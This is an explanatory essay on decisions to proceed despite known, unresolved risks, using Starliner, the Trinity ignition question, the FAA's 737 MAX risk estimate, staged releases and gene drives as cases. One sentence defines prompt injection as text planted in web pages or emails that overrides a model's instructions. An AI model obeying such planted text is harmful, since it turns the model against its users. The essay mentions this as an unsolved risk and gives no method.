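# Going ahead with a known, unresolved risk: release and deployment decisions in the military, engineering, medicine and AI

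## What it means to carry a known risk forward

Organisations often launch, fly, license or release something despite a known risk that they have not removed. Armies begin operations with a gap in their defences, regulators license medicines before anyone understands every side effect, airlines keep an aircraft in service while a replacement part is on order, and AI companies release models with weaknesses that their own testers have found. The fields have no common name for this. Auditors speak of accepting a risk, security staff of deferring a repair, and spaceflight managers of flying "as is". In each case the danger is an open risk, one that people with the power to stop know of and have not resolved when they decide to go ahead.

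### Hazard, risk and what is left over

In safety engineering, a hazard is a condition, and a risk is an estimate of the harm it could cause. *MIL-STD-882E* (Rodriguez, 2012), a presentation on the US military safety standard of the same name, defines a hazard as a real or potential condition that could lead to a mishap, which is an unplanned event resulting in death, injury, illness or damage. Risk combines the severity of the mishap with its probability. A worn brake hose is the same hazard in a car kept in a garage as in one driven across the Alps every week, but the risk is much higher in the car that is driven.

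NASA's *Agency Risk Management Procedural Requirements* (2022), which binds managers at the US space agency, defines a risk by three parts: a scenario in which some source of trouble leads to a loss, the likelihood of that scenario, and its consequence. NASA counts any possible shortfall against a stated objective as a risk, including objectives for cost and schedule. The same risk register can therefore list a late launch and the death of a crew. That helps managers weigh one against the other, but it may also make the trade feel more ordinary than it is.

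NIST, the US standards institute, defines residual risk in its glossary as the portion of risk that remains once security measures are in place. The US military dropped the term, and Rodriguez gives two reasons. First, since March 2007 the Defense Department has required somebody to accept the risk before any exposure of people, equipment or the environment to a known hazard, whereas the older concept called for acceptance only once, after engineers had carried out or exhausted every protective measure. Second, the older concept encouraged staff to "close" hazards, after which they stopped looking for further reductions. The revised standard uses "event risk" for the risk of the system as it stands during a particular test or deployment, and "target risk" for the level that the programme manager plans to reach.

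Putting off a repair nearly always involves two levels of risk, the current one with today's protections and the lower one expected after the repair. A manager who signs for the lower level while operating at the higher one has not accepted the risk that people are running. The term "residual risk" is therefore usable only if it means the risk that remains with the protections now in place, not counting those on order.

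### Acceptance, deferral, ignorance and concealment

Risk acceptance is a recorded decision by a named authority to bear a stated risk, either temporarily or permanently. ISO Guide 73, the international vocabulary of risk management, defines it more loosely as an informed decision to take a particular risk. The dictionary entry *risk acceptance* from SNIA, a data-storage association, repeats this definition and adds that accepted risks remain subject to monitoring and review. Other organisations treat acceptance as more final. The University of Tennessee's *Key ERM Terms* (2025), a glossary for enterprise risk management, defines accepting a risk as tolerating it and taking no additional action.

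Deferral means going ahead with an open risk on the understanding that somebody will deal with it later, whereas permanent acceptance involves no such promise. The two can look identical on paper. Blankson, a cybersecurity practitioner, says the usual form in computer security is a memo that acknowledges a weakness and justifies putting off the repair. These memos are labelled as acceptance, but they describe deferral. Blankson thinks that organisations overuse them, and warns that a memo "only postpones" the risk. Readers can tell which one an organisation has chosen by checking whether the memo names a repair, an owner and a date. If it names none of these, the organisation has probably accepted the risk for good, even if its staff believe they have only deferred it.

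Deferring a risk also requires knowing about it. If a drug's rare side effect appears only after a million prescriptions, the regulator who licensed the drug didn't know about it, and the side effect becomes an open risk when the first reports are confirmed. Deferral also differs from concealment, in which someone knows about a risk and hides it from the people who have to decide or the people exposed. The two can occur together, as when a manufacturer has a defensible plan to ship a product now and repair it in the spring, but hides the defect from its customers.

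In a large organisation, it can be unclear whether a risk is known, because some staff may know about it when the decision-makers do not. Starliner, a capsule that Boeing built to carry astronauts to the International Space Station, flew its first crew in June 2024 and lost five thrusters on the approach. Universe Today's *Report Blames NASA and Boeing for Botched Starliner Flight Test* says investigators found that hardware had operated outside its qualification limits and that NASA managers were not fully aware of what was going on. Staff quoted in Spaceflight Now's *Independent report sharply criticizes NASA management, Boeing for troubled Starliner flight* (2026) described meetings in which leaders dismissed input that did not fit the outcome they wanted, and one person had stopped speaking up. On that account, some of the knowledge in the organisation had no way to reach the decision,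 even without anyone hiding a document.

NASA allows for this by defining risk acceptance as something that "can be deliberate or not". Managers accept a risk without deliberation when, for instance, they choose not to investigate it beyond a first rough look. NASA also treats a decision to proceed past a major project milestone as formal acceptance of all the risk taken on up to that point, knowingly or not, and requires the same justification for it. This implies that managers are responsible for a risk even if they never signed a form accepting it.

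### Four ways in which a risk stays open

Sometimes nobody knows the cause of a known problem. In February 2026, about twenty months after the Starliner flight, NASA's administrator Jared Isaacman said that the root cause of the thruster failures was still unknown, according to WLRN's *NASA chief blames Boeing, agency for failed Starliner astronaut mission* (2026). Engineers can test such a system at length, but they cannot be sure that a repair addresses the cause until they know what it is.

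In other cases the cause is clear but no fix exists. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) uses the example of a heart bypass operation that relieves a man's chest pain but kills 8% of the people who undergo it. The surgeon knows the source of the danger but cannot remove it. AI developers are in a similar position with prompt injection, in which text planted in a web page or an email overrides a model's instructions.

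In other cases, a fix exists but has not been applied. A hospital, for example, may put off installing a supplier's security patch because the installation would take patient records offline for a night. This is the most common case in computing and the easiest to underrate, because each delay is reasonable on its own. Blankson points out that patches become harder to install as systems age, and that an attacker can exploit in sequence weaknesses that look tolerable one by one.

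The size of other risks can't be measured. One of NASA's examples of a threat is a disgruntled employee with access to a protected network. Records of past failures can't provide a trustworthy probability that this person will decide to do harm. For deliberate acts, NASA recommends estimating a "conditional likelihood" instead, which here would be the chance that an attack succeeds if somebody attempts it. A security team can test that, but it is only part of the risk because it doesn't include how often people will attempt attacks.

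One risk can fit more than one of these descriptions. If a fault's cause is unknown, its size is usually poorly known too. The description also changes as work goes on. Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* (2026) reports that by June 2026 engineers had closed all 72 observations from Starliner's crewed flight and 22 of 28 further anomalies. The obstacles to the next flight then included a specific problem, overheating in the housings around the thrusters.

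### Four choices

A decision-maker with an open risk can fix it first, wait for information, go ahead in a narrower form, or go ahead in full under conditions. Starliner is a convenient illustration because NASA has tried something close to each of these with the same spacecraft:

- In June 2024 it went ahead with a crew on board. The investigators later listed technical issues that managers had not fully understood at the time and had still considered acceptable for flight.
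- With the capsule docked at the station, NASA waited for information. Engineers spent weeks on tests and analysis to find out whether it could bring its two astronauts home.
- In September 2024 NASA chose a narrower form and brought the capsule back empty; the astronauts returned months later in a SpaceX capsule. The next flight is narrow as well: Emily B (2026), in *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028*, gives January 2027 as the date for a mission with cargo and no crew.
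- For astronauts the policy is now to fix first. Isaacman ruled out another crew until engineers have understood and corrected the causes. The redesigns will take months if not years, and no astronauts will board before 2028, according to Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule* (2026).

Carrying a known risk forward differs from simply going ahead because it comes with conditions, which can be a limit on use, a substitute protection or a deadline for the repair. For Artemis II, its crewed flight around the Moon, NASA kept a heat shield with a known weakness and changed the re-entry path. Blankson requires every security memo to list the controls that stand in for the missing patch.

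NASA's list of what a manager may do with a risk includes accepting, mitigating, watching and researching it. These options don't specify whether the vehicle keeps flying in the meantime. A team can research a fault while the fleet is grounded or while it is flying, so anyone who reads that a risk is under study still needs to find out whether people are exposed to it during the study.

Waiting has its own consequences. The National Academies' *Manage Risk and Uncertainty* (2026), part of a guide for public officials, warns that not acting eventually becomes a default decision and can rule out options that were open before. Where uncertainty is especially high, the guide recommends splitting a decision into parts across different times and places, so that each part yields information for the next.

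### Why organisations go ahead

The reasons for going ahead recur across fields, and most decisions rest on several at once. Delay can be harmful. The man with the heart condition has had to stop working and is in pain while he decides. An opportunity may also be closing. NASA plans to retire the space station at the end of the decade, so each year spent on repairs leaves less time for Starliner to be useful there. The people in charge may judge the risk small, as Boeing's managers did in August 2024, when they were convinced that engineers understood the thruster problems and that the crew could ride home safely. Some evidence comes only from use, which is why trials of spacecraft and medicines involve people.

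Pressure is another reason organizations go ahead despite a known risk. Isaacman blamed more than 30 launch attempts for what he called "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue", WLRN reports. NASA also wanted a second company besides SpaceX that could carry its crews, and investigators found that this wish at times overrode technical concerns, according to Aerospace America. In commercial markets, the pressure often comes from a rival who may release first.

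### Sound decisions and good outcomes

Such reasons should be judged by the stakes and the odds at the time of the decision. Baron and Hershey quote the decision theorist Ward Edwards: "A decision is therefore a bet", and the quality of a bet depends on what the stakes and odds were when it was made. Most people make the understandable mistake of judging the reasons by what happened next.

The bypass patient in the earlier example is 55 and can expect to live to 65 without the operation and to 70 with it. If the figure of 70 applies to those who survive the surgery, and his chance of surviving is 0.92, the operation offers him relief from pain and an average of 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 more years, compared with 10 without it. If he dies on the operating table, the decision was still as reasonable as it would have been had he lived, because his death doesn't change the calculation.

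People rate the same decision lower when it turns out badly. Baron and Hershey gave 20 students a set of medical decisions and asked them to judge the quality of the thinking on a scale from −3 to 3. A physician's decision to perform a bypass operation scored 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died. Across seven such pairs, the average gap was 0.70. Twenty students is a very small sample, and each saw both versions of every case. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the bypass cases with 692 people who each saw one version, and found a larger effect, between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations. Even participants who said that outcomes ought not to count rated the decision lower when the patient died. Online volunteers reading a paragraph differ from a board of inquiry, but there is no obvious reason why a board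 would be immune to this effect.

A good outcome can also be misleading. Starliner's empty capsule landed safely in September 2024, which seemed to vindicate the Boeing managers who had trusted it to carry a crew. Investigators later established that further propulsion problems during the descent had left it with no backup if anything else had failed, according to Spaceflight Now.

Baron and Hershey describe two legitimate ways to use outcomes as evidence. An outsider who cannot find out what the decision-makers knew may take a disaster as some evidence of a bad decision, especially if the decision-makers have a motive to mislead. And in a series of similar decisions, each result is evidence about the odds for the next, though some results are stronger evidence than others. Suppose a hospital does not know whether its surgeons lose 1% or 8% of their bypass patients. A death is eight times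 as probable under the higher rate as under the lower, so a single death shifts the odds a great deal. A survival is only 0.99 ÷ 0.92, or about 1.08, times as probable under the lower rate, so it hardly shifts them at all. Single successes are therefore weak evidence, yet they reassure people, as they did in the years when space shuttles kept returning with damaged booster seals before the loss of Challenger in 1986.

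Inquiries seldom examine decisions that turned out well. The Starliner investigation is an exception, since NASA put the flight in its most serious class of mishap even though both astronauts came home unhurt. More often, reckless decisions escape scrutiny because they ended well, while careful ones are investigated because they ended badly. The fairest protection against both errors is a record, made before the outcome is known, of what the decision-makers knew, what odds they assumed and which alternatives they rejected.

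### The order of the decision

A record of that kind is built in steps. Somebody identifies the risk and estimates it as well as they can. The decision-makers then choose among fixing it, waiting, starting on a more limited basis and going ahead in full. If they go ahead, they write down a rationale for proceeding, the argument that the open risk is tolerable. An acceptance authority, the person or body entitled to accept a risk of that size, signs it and informs those who will bear the risk. The decision-makers also set limits and an expiry date, after which the acceptance lapses unless somebody renews it. They monitor the risk until that date and then repeat the steps, when it is tempting to renew because nothing has happened so far. Military commanders may have hours for this process and nuclear regulators years, while AI developers follow it largely under rules they wrote themselves.

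## Estimating a risk that cannot be ruled out

An unresolved risk often has almost no history of failure. Before July 1945 nobody had exploded an atomic bomb, and by December 2018 the Boeing 737 MAX had crashed only once. Decision-makers still need to know whether the risk is closer to one in ten or one in ten million. Analysts have to estimate it from test runs without failures, from physical theory, or from estimates for each step in a sequence of events. The resulting figure can be useful, but readers easily forget the assumptions behind it.

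### What a clean test record can show

Suppose engineers run a system 1,000 times and see no failures. The failure rate may be zero, but it need not be. Let p be the chance of failure on each run, and let the runs be independent, meaning that the result of one has no influence on the next. The chance of a clean record over n runs is then (1 − p)^n. By convention, the upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

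(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

When a system has run many times in testing without a failure, statisticians estimate the 95% upper bound on its failure rate by dividing three by the number of runs, which they call the rule of three. After 1,000 clean runs, the bound is about 0.3% per run. If the system then runs a million times a day in service, 3,000 failures a day would be compatible with the test record. To lower the bound to one failure in a million runs, the engineers would need three million clean runs.

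The true rate may be far below the bound, so the bound is not a best guess. The 95% means that if the true rate were above 0.3%, a clean record of this length would turn up less than one time in twenty. It does not mean that the system is 95% likely to be safe. An analyst who starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely and updates on the clean runs gets practically the same limit. A single failure in the 1,000 runs raises the bound to about 0.47%, so a team that dismisses one failure as a fluke lowers its bound by more than a third. The managers of the space shuttle did not have a clean record, since booster seals had come back damaged.

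The rule fails badly if the tests are unlike real use. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008), a paper on estimating the chance of catastrophes, mentions a search routine in Java's standard libraries that contained a bug for nine years before anyone found it. The bug appears only when the routine searches a very large list. A million clean tests on short lists would have given a bound of three in a million, and the routine would still have failed on very large ones.

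The assumption that the runs are independent can fail just as easily. If the 1,000 runs are ten scenarios repeated a hundred times each, and the system behaves identically on every repeat, the engineers have only ten independent trials and a bound of about 26%. If they changed the software after run 600, only the last 400 runs count for the new version, and the bound is 0.75%. If testers recognise only half of the failures they see, the bound doubles.

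The rule does not hold at all against an attacker, who searches for an input that makes the system fail and then uses it repeatedly, rather than picking inputs at random. The tests behind AI developers' capability thresholds have a related weakness, because a skilled user may elicit an ability that the testers missed.

### Trinity and the fear of igniting the air

Some risks have no past trials to count, and one failure would be final. In the summer of 1942, Robert Oppenheimer gathered a small group of physicists at Berkeley to work out how to build an atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, raised the possibility that the heat of the explosion would make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, and that the reaction would spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe doubted it at once, but Oppenheimer took the question to Arthur Compton, who led the bomb research in Chicago. Compton later wrote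 that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run the chance of ending mankind (quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*).

Work on the bomb continued while Emil Konopinski, a physicist working with Teller, checked the calculation in detail. By the first test, Trinity, held in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, the leading physicists considered the question settled, or nearly so. Enrico Fermi offered his colleagues bets on whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere and, if it did, whether it would destroy the world or only New Mexico. James Conant, the president of Harvard, watched the test. The flash was so much brighter and longer than he had expected that he briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

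Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the reasoning in LA-602, a Los Alamos report from 1946. It was written after the test, not before it as some retellings say, so it records an argument that the physicists had already relied on. They asked whether a region of very hot air would gain energy from fusion faster than it lost energy. The air loses energy mainly through radiation. Hot nuclei pass energy to the electrons around them, the electrons radiate it, and the radiation escapes because air is so transparent. LA-602 calls the ratio of losses to gains the safety factor. As long as this ratio stays above 1, the reaction dies out.

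Nobody had measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei react, so the three physicists deliberately overestimated the danger wherever they were unsure. They assumed that every encounter close enough for two nuclei to touch would cause a reaction, and that each reaction would release as much energy as one of the most productive ones they knew of. Even so, energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains shrank as the air got hotter, falling to about 1.6 at a temperature of more than 100 billion degrees.

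That slim margin was tolerable because of a second argument, that no bomb under consideration could heat enough air to such a temperature. The heated region would have to be more than 50 metres in radius, or too much energy would leak out of it. By the report's figures, heating it would take the complete fission of something like a thousand tonnes of material, whereas the Trinity device contained about six kilograms of plutonium. In a fireball that large, radiation would also carry off more energy through an effect that Compton himself had discovered.

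A safety factor measures how wrong the assumptions would have to be before the conclusion changed, not the probability that the conclusion is wrong. A factor of 1.6 on deliberately pessimistic inputs may be more reassuring than a factor of 10 on best guesses. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller did not put odds on being wrong. They wrote that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, mentioned the remote chance of "some other less simple mode of burning", and called for more work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

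The famous odds come from an interview with Compton that the novelist Pearl S. Buck published in 1959. By her account, he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the earth had exceeded about three in a million, and the calculated chance came out slightly lower. The limit is believable as what Compton would have tolerated, but the calculated result is doubtful, because LA-602 contains no probability and no other calculation that produced one has come to light.

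Compton died in 1962, before the figure became controversial. When a magazine article revived it in 1975, Bethe replied that ignition was impossible and had never been a matter of probabilities. He repeated this in a 1991 interview, quoted by the Physics Forums user undefined314, saying that Konopinski's work "put the question really at rest". Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, disagreed in his book *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), arguing that some of the physicists, including Fermi, had gone into the test thinking the chance was very small but not zero. Buck may have turned a safety margin into odds, or Compton may have offered a number to give a lay reader the scale, but the surviving evidence doesn't show which.

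### The chance that the calculation is wrong

Bethe's "impossible" means impossible if the argument is sound. Ord and colleagues build their paper on that condition. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound, and read the vertical bar as "given that". An expert's calculation supplies P(X|A), whereas the decision-maker needs P(X):

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

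Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is one chance in a thousand that its argument is seriously flawed and, if it is, one chance in a thousand that the catastrophe happens. The total risk is then about one in a billion from the case where the argument is sound, plus 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, from the case where it is flawed. That is about a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error, so making the report's calculation more precise would hardly change the total.

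An estimate of one in a thousand for the chance of a serious flaw is, if anything, generous to the experts. Ord and colleagues cite a study of biomedical papers in which the raw retraction rate was about 6 in 100,000. The study's statistical model estimated that the rate would be between 0.1% and 1% if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. In hospitals, where staff know that a mistake can kill a patient, roughly 1 to 2% of drug doses contain a dose error. Physicists checking a calculation about a possible global catastrophe are probably more careful than that, but it is hard to believe they are a million times more careful.

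The other input, P(X|not A), is much weaker. Nobody has data on how often the world ends when an argument for its safety turns out to be wrong, and the figure of one in a thousand is only an illustration. Choosing one in a billion instead would make the correction almost vanish. The formula is therefore a poor way to produce a new estimate, but it shows when an estimate is too small to be informative. To take an extreme case, *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, a 2017 legal study, recounts that a physicist speaking at Oxford put the odds of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10^−40. For anyone deciding whether to switch the machine on, the difference between 10^−40 and 10^−20 doesn't matter, because the chance of a mistake in the reasoning is so much larger than either.

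Ord and colleagues divide the ways a risk estimate can be wrong into errors of theory, model and calculation. The theory may not hold, the model may leave out something that matters, or somebody may make a calculation mistake, as when one team's software for a Mars probe used imperial units and another's expected metric. Los Alamos made a modelling error eight years after LA-602. Its designers expected the hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15, because they had treated one form of lithium in the fuel as inert. Their calculation about reactions between light nuclei was off by a factor of 2.5, which shows that able people with every reason to be careful could miss a reaction. This does not mean that the margin of 1.6 in LA-602 was too thin, since the two numbers measure different things and LA-602 used worst-case inputs.

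When the calculated risk is 40%, an error could just as well mean that the true risk is lower. When it is one in a billion, there is almost no room below it, so almost any mistake that matters means the true risk is higher. Any argument might be flawed, but a risk can still pass if it is also supported by a second argument that doesn't share the weaknesses of the first. If each has one chance in a thousand of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both fail is one in a million. Two calculations that use the same unmeasured reaction rate are not independent.

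For most decisions the correction is too small to matter. Adding one chance in a million to the risk of a house fire makes no practical difference, but adding it to the risk of an event that would kill a billion people adds a thousand expected deaths. The correction also means that a calculation alone could not have shown that the risk was below Compton's supposed limit. If the calculation had one chance in a thousand of being flawed, the physicists would still have needed reason to believe that the chance of disaster, given a flaw, was less than 0.3%.

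### The 737 MAX after the first crash

Aviation regulators deal with larger probabilities and have far more data, but an estimate for an airliner can still depend on one untested input. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. Its flight software included a function, MCAS, that could push the nose down without a pilot's command and relied on a single sensor measuring the angle of the oncoming air. The sensor was faulty, and according to the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), MCAS activated more than 20 times while the pilots tried to counter it.

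In an emergency directive on 7 November, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, told crews to respond with the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser. The stabiliser is the movable tail surface that helps to set the aircraft's pitch. The directive was an interim measure to lower the risk until Boeing had rewritten the software, which the FAA expected it to do by July 2019.

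In early December, FAA staff estimated the risk with the agency's Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology, or TARAM. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) gives its general formula:

fleet risk = expected number of occurrences × chance that an occurrence ends in an accident × severity

The number of occurrences depends on how often the fault appears, how many aircraft there are, how much they fly and how long they will remain in service. For the MAX, the staff assumed a fleet of 4,800 aircraft over 30 years. They also assumed that 1 crew in 100 would fail to deal with MCAS when it misfired. AIN Online's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) adds that the other 99 were assumed to react successfully within 10 seconds. For severity, the staff assumed that a crash would kill everyone on board and five people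 on the ground for every hundred in the aircraft.

The FAA estimated that if Boeing never fixed MCAS, the fleet would have more than 15 fatal crashes and 2,900 deaths over its life, even with the directive in force. The estimate is the FAA's own, although Republicans on the committee called the committee's report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. If one crew in a hundred failed to handle a misfire, 15 crashes imply about 1,500 misfires. TARAM's guideline for corrective action in a passenger fleet is 0.02 fatal crashes over the remaining life, and the estimate was hundreds of times higher.

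The FAA had to decide whether the aircraft could carry passengers until the problem was fixed. Nobody there proposed leaving it unfixed. The form for the FAA's review board, published in the House Transportation Committee's hearing record (2020), describes the interim risk as "sufficiently low to allow continued operations". The aircraft kept flying, and Boeing kept delivering new ones.

The committee's report spreads the 15 crashes evenly over 30 years, or one every two years. At that rate, the eight months from the analysis to the end of July 2019 would bring 0.33 expected crashes (15 × 8 ÷ 360), or a 28% chance of at least one. Good Morning America gives the fleet's life as about 45 years, which would lower the expected number to 0.22. But the estimate of 15 crashes is for 4,800 aircraft, and there were only 387 in March 2019.

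Counting by aircraft-years gives a much smaller number. Fifteen crashes over 144,000 aircraft-years (4,800 aircraft × 30 years) is about one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years. If the fleet averaged 400 aircraft over the eight months, it would fly about 267 aircraft-years, with 0.028 expected crashes, or a 1 in 36 chance of a crash. This fits the FAA's model better than the even spread, and it explains how the same analysis could contain both 15 future crashes and a recommendation to keep flying.

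Even so, 1 chance in 36 of losing an airliner is high. At about 193 deaths per crash, that is roughly five expected deaths, while TARAM's guideline sets a maximum of three for the period until a fix is in place. The conversion is too rough to show whether the FAA's own figure was above or below that limit, but the decision was evidently close to it, assuming that 99 crews in 100 would cope.

On 10 March 2019, about three months after the analysis, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. By the same arithmetic, the expected number of crashes in those three months was about 0.01. If half of all crews were unable to cope, it would have been nearer 0.5. The second crash was therefore strong evidence that the assumption about pilots was wrong.

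### What the FAA assumed about pilots

Some of that evidence existed before the second crash. The day before the Lion Air accident, another crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft and landed safely. One of the two crews known to have faced it by December had therefore lost the aircraft. Two cases prove little, especially since the crash prompted the analysis, but they don't support a failure rate of 1 in 100. Boeing also had evidence from 2012, when one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to an MCAS misfire in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. The House Transportation Committee found no record that Boeing had told the FAA about this.

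The figure also depended on crews recognising the fault. John Cox, an accident investigator and former airline pilot, told the House Transportation Committee that about seven warnings begin together as the aircraft leaves the ground, including a loud device that shakes the control column in the pilot's hands. Boeing and the FAA had certified the aircraft on the assumption that pilots would respond within three seconds. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, testified that responding that quickly requires a familiar cue and a well-practised procedure. The pilots had neither, and most had never heard of MCAS. An FAA manager had removed the only mention of it from the draft directive. The agency's reason was that an unfamiliar name might confuse crews in an emergency. Endsley pointed out that the cues from a misfiring MCAS differed from those of an ordinary runaway stabiliser,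 so crews would take longer to see that the procedure applied.

Stephen Dickson, who became head of the FAA after the crashes, defended the agency by arguing that TARAM is one tool among several and that the FAA had acted within days by issuing the directive and requiring a redesign. Both points are fair. But until the redesign was ready, the directive could protect passengers only if pilots reacted correctly, and the estimate already assumed that they nearly always would. If that assumption was wrong, the estimate was wrong and the directive was inadequate.

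The correction that Ord and colleagues propose for tiny probabilities is also useful here. Suppose the FAA's staff had been 80% confident in the figure of 1 crew in 100 and had given a 20% chance to a much worse figure, say 1 in 3. The expected number of crashes over the eight months would have been 0.8 × 0.028 + 0.2 × 0.93, or about 0.21, seven times the 0.028 expected if the 1 in 100 figure were certain. Expected deaths would have been around 40, far above the guideline of three. A 20% doubt was reasonable, since one of two crews had already been lost.

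TARAM did not require anyone to make such a calculation. Congress ordered a review of the method in 2020 after questions about the MAX analysis, according to the Inquirer's *Independent review urges updates to FAA risk reports* (2022). Reviewers appointed by the National Academies found that TARAM had no proper way to assess how reliably crews perform in real conditions. Its guidance called for comparing a single figure with a threshold, without a range of uncertainty. The reviewers recommended that the FAA collect data on how crews perform across the full range of conditions in civil aviation and set rules for how to account for uncertainty in the decision. By then, the FAA had acknowledged to Congress that the pilot response times it used came from industry-wide assumptions, which had not allowed for the full range of pilot experience worldwide.

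## Choosing between going ahead, waiting and a smaller first step

Even if the FAA had known the exact chance of a second 737 MAX crash, its decision on whether to ground the aircraft would also have depended on what waiting would achieve and what would be lost by waiting. A short formula combines these three inputs. They are usually rough estimates, but the formula shows which of them an argument for going ahead relies on.

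### The arithmetic of delay

Let p be the chance that a product has a serious flaw, L the loss if an organisation releases it with that flaw, and s the chance that waiting finds and removes the flaw if there is one. Let c be the cost of each month of delay and m the number of months. Releasing now has an expected cost of p·L. Waiting costs c·m, plus the expected loss from flaws that the extra work misses, p·(1 − s)·L. Waiting is therefore cheaper when:

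p·s·L > c·m

In an invented example, a software company estimates a 2% chance that its product has a serious flaw, which would cause a $2 billion loss. Two more months of work would have a 70% chance of removing the flaw if it exists, but each month of delay costs $10 million in lost benefit. Releasing now has an expected cost of 0.02 × $2 billion, or $40 million. Waiting has an expected cost of $32 million, made up of $20 million for the delay and $12 million (0.02 × 0.3 × $2 billion) for the chance that the flaw exists and the extra work fails to remove it. Waiting therefore has the lower expected cost, even though there is a 98% chance that the product has no serious flaw and the company gives up $20 million without preventing a loss.

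If the extra work had only a 0.3 chance of removing the flaw, waiting would cost $20 million + $28 million = $48 million, and the company should release now. Waiting and releasing now cost the same when that chance, s, is 0.5.

Pricing each month separately also helps. If the work removes the same share of the remaining risk each month, a total reduction of 0.7 over two months means about 45% a month. The first month then lowers the expected loss by $18 million, well above its $10 million cost. The second lowers it by $9.9 million, slightly less than it costs, and a third would clearly cost more than it saved.

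The philosopher Nick Bostrom finds a similar pattern in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which models when to launch an AI far more capable than people. An early launch is best when safety progress is very slow, because waiting achieves little. If progress is very fast, a short wait is enough to get most of the gain. The best wait is longest when progress is fairly slow but still worth waiting for. If the initial risk is extremely high and hardly falls, the best choice in the model is never to launch. The simple formula leaves out that choice because it only compares releasing now with releasing later, and so assumes that the product is worth releasing at some point.

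### What a small first step adds

In a staged release, the company in the example could give the product to 5% of its users for the same two months. It would forgo 95% of the benefit, or $19 million. A flaw would harm only those 5% of users, so the expected harm during the trial would be $2 million. If real use raised the chance of catching the flaw to 0.9, the expected harm from missing it would add another $4 million. The total is $25 million, less than either alternative.

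Nearly all of that advantage comes from better detection. If the trial caught the flaw no more often than waiting does, it would cost $33 million, slightly more than waiting.

Software engineers call a small trial release a canary, after the birds that miners took underground to detect gas. In an example from Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter for engineers who run online services, a faulty version fails on 20% of requests but receives only 5% of the traffic, so the overall error rate is 1%. Google's engineers use canaries because no test environment matches real use exactly, but they warn that a small trial can miss faults. Some faults appear only under heavy load, so a trial at a quiet hour won't reveal them, and an overall error rate of 1% is easy to overlook unless somebody tracks the new version separately.

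The organisation must also be able to end the trial. For AI models, *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends starting with access through the developer's servers, where the developer can update or withdraw every copy if a problem appears.

The next table gives the expected cost of each choice in the invented example, in millions of dollars, with one assumption changed at a time.

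| Assumption | Release now | Wait two months | Release to 5% first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 40 | 32 | 25 |
| Waiting finds 30% of flaws | 40 | 48 | 25 |
| Chance of a flaw is 1% | 20 | 26 | 22 |
| Chance of a flaw is 10% | 200 | 80 | 49 |
| Harm does not shrink with the number of users | 40 | 32 | 59 |

### When a small trial is as dangerous as a full release

In the last row of the table, a flaw does its full damage however few people have the product. The trial then costs $19 million in lost benefit and $40 million in expected harm, or about $59 million. Better detection no longer helps, because the damage is done by the time anyone detects the flaw. The company loses almost as much benefit as it would by waiting, and the trial does not reduce the expected harm.

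Gene drives, a biological example, are engineered stretches of DNA that copy themselves into the matching chromosome, so that an animal passes them to far more than the usual half of its offspring. In *Current CRISPR gene drive systems are likely to be highly invasive*, Noble, Adlam and colleagues (2018) simulated releases into a wild population of 500. Even when they assumed that the drive copied itself successfully only half the time and made its carriers 10% less fit, releasing ten animals nearly guaranteed that it would spread. When they simulated five linked populations, an average of one migrant every two generations made escape to another population virtually certain.

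These are simulations, and Noble and colleagues limit them to drives that alter a population, since a drive designed to shrink one might die out before it escaped. But if the simulations are right, a field trial on an island with occasional boat traffic may amount to a release everywhere the species lives. *Conservation demands safe gene drive* points out that a 2016 report by the US National Academies had recommended field trials. *Daisy-chain gene drives for the alteration of local populations* proposes a design that would make a small trial possible again. It splits the drive into a chain of elements, each of which helps the next to spread. Nothing helps the first element spread, so the drive stops spreading after some generations.

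A trial can also grow past its limits without anyone's permission. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on its own servers and planned to later release the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model). According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), somebody leaked the weights after 12 days. Anyone planning a staged release should therefore consider how likely the limits are to hold, as well as how much harm would occur within them.

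### Harm that nobody can undo

If a company can withdraw a faulty update within an hour, L is an hour's damage. If the harm is permanent, L includes the damage in every later year, and the company can't act on anything it learns afterwards.

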